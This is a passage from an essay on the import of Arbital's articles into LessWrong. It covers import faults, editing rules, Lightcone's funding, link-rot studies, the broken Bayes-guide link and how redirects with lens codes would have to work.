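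Readers reported other faults after the import. In the comments on *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, one reader pointed out typos in the article on category theory, a branch of mathematics. They guessed that "terminal object" had been a link with an "s" after it, and that the import had changed it back to the singular. If this is right, other pages may have the same fault, because writers often adapt a link's wording to fit the sentence. Nobody in that discussion reported a fix for the typos. Another reader found that the link to *Pivotal Act* was broken, and someone replied that it was fixed.

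Some imported pages were also missing from the search box that people use to add tags to posts. On the discussion page for *Orthogonality Thesis*, a commenter noticed that this happened to tags nobody had yet edited on LessWrong. A trivial edit, such as adding a space at the end of a paragraph, seemed to fix the problem. This suggests that the search index adds a page when someone saves it, and that the import program skipped this step. Morpheus's edit may have been such a fix. These edits give each page a misleading new date, so it would be better for the team to rebuild the index, and they may have done so since.

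These are minor errors for an import of this size. The missing tags probably did the most harm, because a writer who couldn't find a tag might have thought LessWrong had no page on the subject. None of the reported errors changes the meaning of an argument, although readers are much more likely to notice a broken link than a missing "not".

### Who may change a page

*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* invites anyone to edit the pages, especially unfinished ones, but sets a "substantially higher bar" for edits to Arbital's best pages, particularly those in a single author's voice. It does not explain who judges the edits or how. The higher bar does not prevent edits, since Morpheus changed *Orthogonality Thesis* on the first day. Only administrators can assign pages to categories, though one person answering questions thought this might need to change.

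The LessWrong team controls the text in practice. Yudkowsky has a say in when the old addresses redirect to LessWrong, but the announcement mentions no similar right over edits to his articles.

On LessWrong, a critic who wants to do more than correct a mistake can write a lens, which sits beside the article. Christiano's experience on Arbital in 2015 is a good argument for this design. He supposed he was allowed to add counterarguments to the article itself, but said that nothing about the site made it feel natural. Andreev advised him to post each objection as a comment, or to create a new page if he wanted to go into detail. For an essay with a disputed thesis, a lens with Christiano's case would work better than a compromise text that neither he nor Yudkowsky believes.

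The design is less suitable for keeping an article up to date. *Orthogonality Thesis* describes the state of some technical research "as of early 2017". The higher bar for edits may make an editor hesitate to revise this, and if the newer information is in a lens, readers who never open the other tabs will not see it. Lenses also compete for likes from LessWrong users, many of whom came to the site because they admire Yudkowsky, so a good criticism may take a long time to overtake the original, if it ever does.

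Even the commenter who made the main case for lenses added in a footnote that a wiki first has to get people to care about it. Another reader was unsure whether the idea would work but looked forward to finding out. A third couldn't see how to create a lens because the menu with that option didn't open at first.

One commenter suggested turning Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, his earlier essays on rationality, into wiki pages because they were too important to LessWrong for an author to be able to veto changes. The team's rule for Arbital gives authors more control than that, which is probably better for preservation. People have cited these pages by name for years, and a reader who follows a citation needs to find roughly the argument the citing writer had in mind.

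### Dependence on one host

All this assumes that LessWrong stays online, which depends on Lightcone Infrastructure raising enough money. Large grants used to cover much of the cost. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* (2023) describes two grants worth $2.96 million over two years, most of it for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. By the end of 2025, Lightcone was relying on private donors. It said many of its former institutional funders had reduced or ended their support because of political or institutional constraints.

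Lightcone's appeal of December 2025, which is also on GreaterWrong, gives these figures for the donations it used that year:

- About $1.7 million went on LessWrong and the organisation's other non-profit projects.
- About $400,000 covered the losses of Lighthaven, its conference centre in Berkeley, which earned $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million.
- $1 million paid the previous year's interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, which Lightcone had postponed.

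The $3.1 million total almost exactly matched the donations Lightcone received. Lightcone expected to need about $2 million for 2026 because it had no more postponed interest to pay. If it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, it expected to shut down and begin selling Lighthaven. The imported Arbital pages depend on the same finances as Lighthaven, a mortgaged conference centre.

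Lightcone Infrastructure seems to have raised the money. *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had reached $1,457,155 on one donation platform, and Lightcone later gave a total of $1,458,355 from 69 supporters. That is only just above the threshold, but it doesn't include donations made in other ways. LessWrong was still running well into 2026. But this was the second winter in a row that Lightcone had needed millions of dollars from donors for the following year, so the same risk is likely to return.

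Lightcone reports almost twice as many LessWrong users in 2025 as in previous years, and it spent about eight months of staff time rebuilding the site's software. The appeal promises that LessWrong's content will end up "in a fine place" if Lightcone closes, but does not name one. Its author also doubts that they would want to run the site on a much smaller budget in the long run. A read-only copy of the articles would cost very little to host. Most of the expense is in editing, search and moderation, which the original Arbital lost first.

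Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of its database for anyone to download, but LessWrong does not appear to offer anything similar. A volunteer could probably copy the imported pages through LessWrong's API while the site is working, but no one is known to have copied the pages together with their histories.

If LessWrong disappeared, GreaterWrong's Arbital viewer would probably have the most recent independent text of *Orthogonality Thesis*, provided it uses stored copies. The static copy on obormot.net, which still lists the article in its index, and emmab's download would both have the text and comments from June 2019. StampyAI's dataset has Arbital articles without the comments. None of these is known to include the 33 revisions, and none would have what people have written on LessWrong since the import. Readers could still find the argument, but it would be much harder to prove when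 Yudkowsky added the passage about Christiano.

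## Broken links, redirects and the cost to readers

When an old arbital.com link leads to an error, a copy of the page on LessWrong or a mirror is little help to readers who don't know it exists. The LessWrong team planned to redirect the old addresses to its own pages and hoped to do so within weeks of the import, but no public confirmation of the redirects has turned up.

### Three ways a link can fail

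Each kind of failure needs a different remedy:

- The page is gone because somebody deleted it or shut down the server. The reader needs a copy, such as a snapshot in a web archive.
- The page exists, but the link doesn't reach it. It may have moved, or the server may be too slow to deliver it. The reader needs a working address.
- The link works, but the text has changed since somebody cited it. The reader needs a copy from the right date.

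Most complaints about Arbital concerned pages that still existed but did not load. Changed text is harder to notice. Someone who follows a link to *Orthogonality Thesis* from a 2016 discussion of its "second argument" gets a working page, but its arguments are now in a different order.

Large studies of link rot mostly count pages that are gone. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible ten years later. If the loss had been steady, about 4.7% of the remaining pages would have disappeared each year. But newer pages disappeared faster, and about one in five pages from 2021 were gone after two years.

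Pew Research Center sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, an archive that regularly copies parts of the web. The sample covered every year from 2013 to 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of the pages were inaccessible, 16% because they were missing from sites that still worked and 9% because their sites had disappeared. In a separate sample of 50,000 English Wikipedia articles, 11% of the reference links were dead.

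Pew counted a page as inaccessible only if the request returned one of nine error codes showing that the page or its server was gone. A page that takes 20 seconds to load or shows only an empty frame does not return such a code, so Pew's method would probably have counted Arbital as accessible for most of its decline.

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often pages fail in ways that this kind of test misses. In October 2026, Zhang requested 10,307 addresses and examined the replies that had the normal status code, 200. When a simple download program requested real pages, 20.9% of these successful replies lacked the page's main content. An AI model assigned the labels, and a check on part of the data suggests that the true share is somewhat lower. On popular sites, the most common fault was a frame with menus but little or none of the article, as on Arbital.

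Zhang also opened the pages in a real browser, which waited up to eight seconds for each to finish loading. Some Arbital pages took 15 seconds or more, so they would probably have failed this test too.

A page that fails to load can also be mistaken for one whose text has changed. Zhang checked whether web pages still supported the claims that cited them. When every reply with status 200 counted as the page, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have changed without notice. The figure fell to 5.8% when Zhang counted only replies with real content. Rates are much higher in studies that count any change. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites Massicotte and Botter's 2017 study of doctoral theses, in which 23% of the web references were dead and about half showed signs of changed content. The two results are compatible because a page can change a good deal and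 still support the sentence that cites it.

These percentages describe thousands of unrelated sites and are not estimates for Arbital. All of Arbital's pages depended on one program, so a single fault could affect every link to them at once.

### The Bayes guide

The clearest case of readers losing something to a broken link involves Arbital's guide to Bayes' rule, which replaced an essay Yudkowsky had first published in 2003. He put a notice at the top of the old essay, *Bayes’ Theorem*, sending readers to the Arbital guide: "Please read that instead. Seriously. I mean it." According to the notice, several of the essay's interactive demonstrations had stopped working, but an archive had a mostly functional version.

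The link to Arbital worked in May 2018. In *Back to Basics*, a blogger describes looking up the old essay for a friend, seeing the notice and following its link to the Arbital guide. The guide's explanation depended on what readers said about their experience. The blogger liked it, particularly its diagrams and treatment of p-values.

One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Bayes' rule commented that the link broke after they had chosen a path on Arbital, and recommended a video by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel on YouTube. Another reader thanked them and reported the same problem. Neither comment has a clear date.

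The comment suggests that the guide's opening page loaded but the next step failed. If so, a program that tested only the link on the Forum would have missed the problem. The opening page was little use by itself, because its main purpose was to send people to the right explanation.

The old essay was an awkward substitute for the guide. The Forum's reading list on Bayes' theorem includes both, but a reader who tried the essay after the link to the guide failed would have found a notice sending them back to the guide. The essay was still there below the notice, so they could learn from it. LessWrong's copy has a shorter note that the guide replaces the essay.

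The mirrors did not fully solve the problem either. GreaterWrong's copy of Arbital's *Bayes' rule* shows the question about which case fits the reader best, but the answers include raw instructions to Arbital's software, such as "wants:" followed by the name of a subject. Readers have to work out for themselves which page to open next, so a working video may well have been the better recommendation.

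### Links from other places

Similar complaints are hard to find elsewhere, apart from the one on LessWrong's old wiki about the orthogonality page. Nobody seems to have counted the Arbital links in research papers, Wikipedia or reading lists for alignment courses, and no report of a specific broken link has turned up. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that those links worked, because a PDF has no comment section where readers can report a dead link, as a forum post does, and its author may be unable to correct the published version.

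The harm from a broken link also depends on what the writer used the link for. In a LessWrong discussion of Nick Bostrom's arguments, one commenter quoted a more precise definition of the orthogonality thesis from Arbital's page, so readers can follow the discussion without opening the page.

Geraschenko asked Yudkowsky whether an AI could have the goal of maximising phlogiston, a substance that early chemists wrongly believed in, just as it could have the goal of maximising paperclips. In his 2016 reply, Yudkowsky said the two cases were alike and gave an arbital.com address for the supporting argument, which is about an AI that considers only classical atomic hypotheses. LessWrong's copy of the comment still shows that address. If it doesn't work, readers have Yudkowsky's conclusion without the argument for it.

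### What a redirect has to do

A redirect can repair links in places that nobody will ever edit, including old papers and the Arbital articles in StampyAI's dataset. It works like this:

1. The reader's browser sends the old address to the server for arbital.com. This includes anything after a question mark, which is where Arbital put the code for a lens.
2. The server finds the matching LessWrong address, using a general rule or a table.
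3. It replies with the new address and a code such as 301, which means that the page has moved permanently.
4. The browser requests the new address from LessWrong.

Someone therefore has to keep paying for the name arbital.com and run a small server there, even after the last article has moved. The difficult part is step 2, because people have linked to Arbital in several ways:

| Old address | What it leads to | What the redirect needs | What a simpler rule would lose |
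|---|---|---|---|
| arbital.com/p/1y | *Orthogonality Thesis* | A table matching page IDs with LessWrong pages | Nothing, if the table is complete, because the address has no lens |
| arbital.com/p/solomonoff_induction/?l=1hh | The dialogue on Solomonoff induction | The page's alias and the lens code | The dialogue. The reader would get the main page on the subject. |
| arbital.com/p/5c?lens=4657963068455733951 | The argument Yudkowsky recommended to Geraschenko | The page ID and a table of old lens numbers | The version of the page that contains the argument |
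| arbital.com/p/1m1 | Geraschenko's comment | A table matching old comments with their new addresses | The comment. A table of articles alone would have no entry for 1m1. |

LessWrong can match the code "1y" to a page only if it has kept Arbital's page IDs. The LessWrong team probably had the complete list of IDs from Arbital's database, but an outsider could reconstruct much of it from emmab's scrape. For example, the scrape's record for Arbital's page about itself contains the readable address and the name of a data file, 3d.json, which gives the page's ID.

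Readable names are easier to transfer, but Arbital's authors could change a page's alias, and links copied before the change would still use the old one. A complete redirect table therefore needs the former aliases too. LessWrong also had its own pages before the import, so a rule that matched pages by name could occasionally lead to a different text.

#### Keeping the lens

LessWrong's software can already handle at least some addresses that contain Arbital's lens codes. On the Alignment Forum, an address that combines the alias for Arbital's *Bayes' rule* page with a lens code opens the Guide, one of that page's lenses. The Guide also has a readable address there. A redirect for this kind of link might need to do little more than replace the site's name.

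A redirect would have to keep all the rest of the address, including the part after the question mark, which selects the lens. Many web servers compare a redirect rule only with the part before the question mark, so a programmer can easily lose the lens by forgetting the part after it. Someone looking for the Bayes guide would then arrive at the main article, which is less suitable for beginners. In a comment on the static copy of Arbital's article, Eric Rogstad recommends the "Guide" tab to readers who don't already know the subject well. On LessWrong, readers who realised they were on the wrong tab could find the guide by trying the others.

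If a redirect ignored lenses, readers following an old link to the dialogue on Solomonoff induction would land on the main page instead. They might not realise, because the main page is about the right subject and nothing on it would look like an error. The dialogue would be hidden again, just after the import had made it easier to find.

The long lens number needs more work. It probably comes from an earlier numbering system. It can't be a three-character code such as 1hh written in another way, because a number that large takes twelve characters even when written with all ten digits and 26 letters. The server therefore needs a list that matches the old numbers with the lenses. The programmer also has to store the number as text, because JavaScript, the language LessWrong's pages run on, would round an ordinary number of this size to a multiple of 1,024, and the rounded number wouldn't match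 any entry in the list.

Page 5c is probably *Ontology identification problem*, judging by its subject, which is an AI whose understanding of the world changes as it becomes smarter. The article is easy to find because it is on LessWrong's list of recommended pages, but a reader who wants the particular argument still needs to know which version Yudkowsky meant.

Comments are the easiest part to forget when setting up redirects. Ideally, a link to Geraschenko's objection would redirect to the comment itself. If that were too much work, redirecting to LessWrong's discussion page for *Orthogonality Thesis* would still be far better than showing an error.

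The worst solution would be to redirect every unknown address to LessWrong's home page. Branwen complains in *Archiving URLs* that site owners who do this hide missing pages. A reader who lands on the home page cannot tell whether the article has moved or no longer exists, and a link checker will record the link as working. Zhang requested made-up addresses on about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered responded as if the page existed.

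### The promised redirects

The LessWrong team made the redirects conditional on Yudkowsky's approval. According to a footnote in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, this might require "non-trivial updates to the current features and UI". The team had no fixed timeline but hoped to finish within a few weeks.

There seems to be no later announcement that Yudkowsky approved, that the redirects went live or that the team dropped the plan. A copy of the original announcement, dating from July 2025 or later, still has the promise in the future tense at least four months after the import. That doesn't show much, since people rarely update old announcements.

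The lens codes that work on the Alignment Forum are slightly better evidence that somebody prepared for redirects, since LessWrong users would have little reason to type Arbital's codes. But the team also wanted people to be able to link directly to a lens, and reusing the existing codes may have been convenient. The working codes show that LessWrong can handle some of the old links correctly, but not that arbital.com redirects anyone there.

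There is similarly no documentation of how the old addresses behave in 2026. Anyone can check by opening the four addresses in the table. Testing all four is important because a redirect that works for 1y may still fail for a lens or a comment.

There was good reason to ask Yudkowsky before redirecting all arbital.com visitors. The redirect would make old links work again, but readers could no longer easily open the original pages, even if their server still worked. Any text or feature that the import missed would therefore be harder to find. The footnote suggests that the team expected Yudkowsky might want changes to LessWrong before agreeing, and such changes could have caused a long delay.

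A redirect also sends readers to a page that others can edit. Someone who cited *Orthogonality Thesis* in 2019 cited Yudkowsky's older wording of the strong thesis, but readers following the link would arrive at the corrected version. This is an improvement for most readers, but a historian checking the quotation would need the revision history or a mirror.

Keeping a static copy at the old address would avoid this. When LessWrong was preparing to replace its first version, a user suggested a similar approach, keeping the old site as a static archive and redirecting the old links there. For Arbital, a static copy would preserve the page that each writer had linked to, and a line at the top could point to LessWrong's current version. But search engines and new readers would have two versions to choose from, and nobody would correct the static one.

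### Why redirects need upkeep

The LessWrong team has already had one redirect fail. Agentfoundations.org was MIRI's forum for technical alignment research before the Alignment Forum replaced it. Its posts moved to the Alignment Forum, and a team member set up a redirect from the old addresses. A user later noticed that the old links no longer worked, which had broken references in many posts on decision theory. The team member thought something had gone wrong in the previous few months.

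In the user's example, the old address ended in "item?id=32". The redirect correctly replaced agentfoundations.org with alignmentforum.org but kept the ending, and the Alignment Forum had no page at that address. A further step should have matched number 32 with the post *Exploiting EDT*, which was still online at a different address, but that step failed.

An edit to the user's comment, dated 14 October, confirms that the team fixed the problem, even for links to individual comments. This is encouraging for Arbital because it shows the team can build the most demanding kind of redirect. But a user who knew the old site had to notice the failure first, and by then the links had apparently been broken for months.

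An Arbital redirect could fail in the same way, since it would also have to replace the site's name and then look up a code. The risk is highest when LessWrong changes its software. *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)* describes a move to a new host with an updated codebase and warns that users are more likely than usual to meet new bugs. The post does not mention Arbital, but old links are easy to overlook during such a move because the people testing the new site mostly use current addresses.

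Branwen regards redirects as an early sign that a link will break, so he replaces redirected links on his own site with their final addresses. Site owners often maintain redirects for a while after a move, until a later change breaks them or someone abandons the old domain, which ends all its redirects at once. Anyone who maintains a page with Arbital links could update them now, whether or not the redirects work.

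Redirects can also still work but lead to the wrong page. *Beyond "[at]"* (2026), a study of the homepages of 17,712 computer scientists, found that 26.0% of the reachable homepages redirected visitors. Of those redirects, 36.1% no longer led to a page about the scholar. These make up about 9% of reachable homepages, and a check for error codes alone could miss them.

### What the broken links cost

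Broken links certainly wasted some readers' time, and a few readers gave up on Arbital and learned from something else. It is much harder to show that broken links are why few people read the alignment pages.

In *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, the LessWrong team tentatively attributes the small readership to Arbital's lack of popularity ("perhaps because the platform didn't take off"). Broken links could have reduced that readership further, but they can't explain why it was small to begin with, since the site had few readers even while Andreev was working on it full time and most pages loaded.

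The mirrors are further evidence that access was not the main obstacle. From June 2019, anyone who knew about them could read the alignment pages without waiting for the old server. Yet the LessWrong team member who recommended the reading list in 2025 had not encountered the concept of epistemic and instrumental efficiency before then. This person worked on a site closely connected with Arbital's subject, and a fast copy of the page on it had been available for more than five years. Presumably they had never had a reason to open it. The import gave people a reason by presenting the pages to an existing audience in a recommended order.

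A mirror helps only people who know about it. Someone who clicks a dead Arbital link sees nothing to suggest that GreaterWrong has a copy. The Effective Altruism Forum reader who found a substitute for the Bayes guide recommended a video and did not mention a mirror. They may have preferred the video or commented before the mirrors existed, but they may well have been unaware of the mirrors.

Most of the readers affected were probably learning about probability. During its mathematics period, Arbital had 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's older Bayes essay. If they kept coming at that rate for the next seven years and one visit in five failed, about 25,000 to 100,000 visits would have failed, mostly by people who wanted to understand Bayes' rule. Both assumptions are guesses, so these numbers only indicate the possible scale. Those readers could also turn to many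 other explanations of the subject.

The alignment pages had fewer readers but were harder to replace. A newcomer could learn about the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's book, but would have had more trouble finding a substitute for a specialised page such as *Problem of fully updated deference*. The greatest harm may have come from links in texts that relied on a particular Arbital argument without repeating it, such as Yudkowsky's reply to Geraschenko, but nobody knows how many such links there are.

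An analyst could measure much of the cost to readers from the old server's logs, which would show how many people requested each page, which site they came from and how long the server took to respond. A count of error codes would miss visitors who received only an empty frame, so the analyst would have to compare requests for frames with later requests for their contents. If 1,000 visitors requested the frame of *Corrigibility* and the server delivered the text to only 700 of them, up to 300 readers left or met an error. The 300 would include crawlers that don't run scripts, so the analyst would have to remove those first.

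Those logs may no longer exist. Google normally deletes this kind of record after about a month unless the customer arranges to keep it, and there is no sign that anyone did. If the redirects are working, their logs could show how many people still use the old links and where they find them. LessWrong's traffic figures could then show whether visits to the imported pages rose when the redirects went live. Such a rise would be much better evidence of the harm from broken links than the rise that presumably followed the import, because the team were also recommending the pages to every visitor then.

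Common Crawl's collections are public, so a volunteer could search them for links to arbital.com without help from LessWrong or MIRI and count how many sites used those links each year. This would show which pages people relied on and whether writers stopped linking to Arbital as it became slower. It would also produce a list of links to repair.
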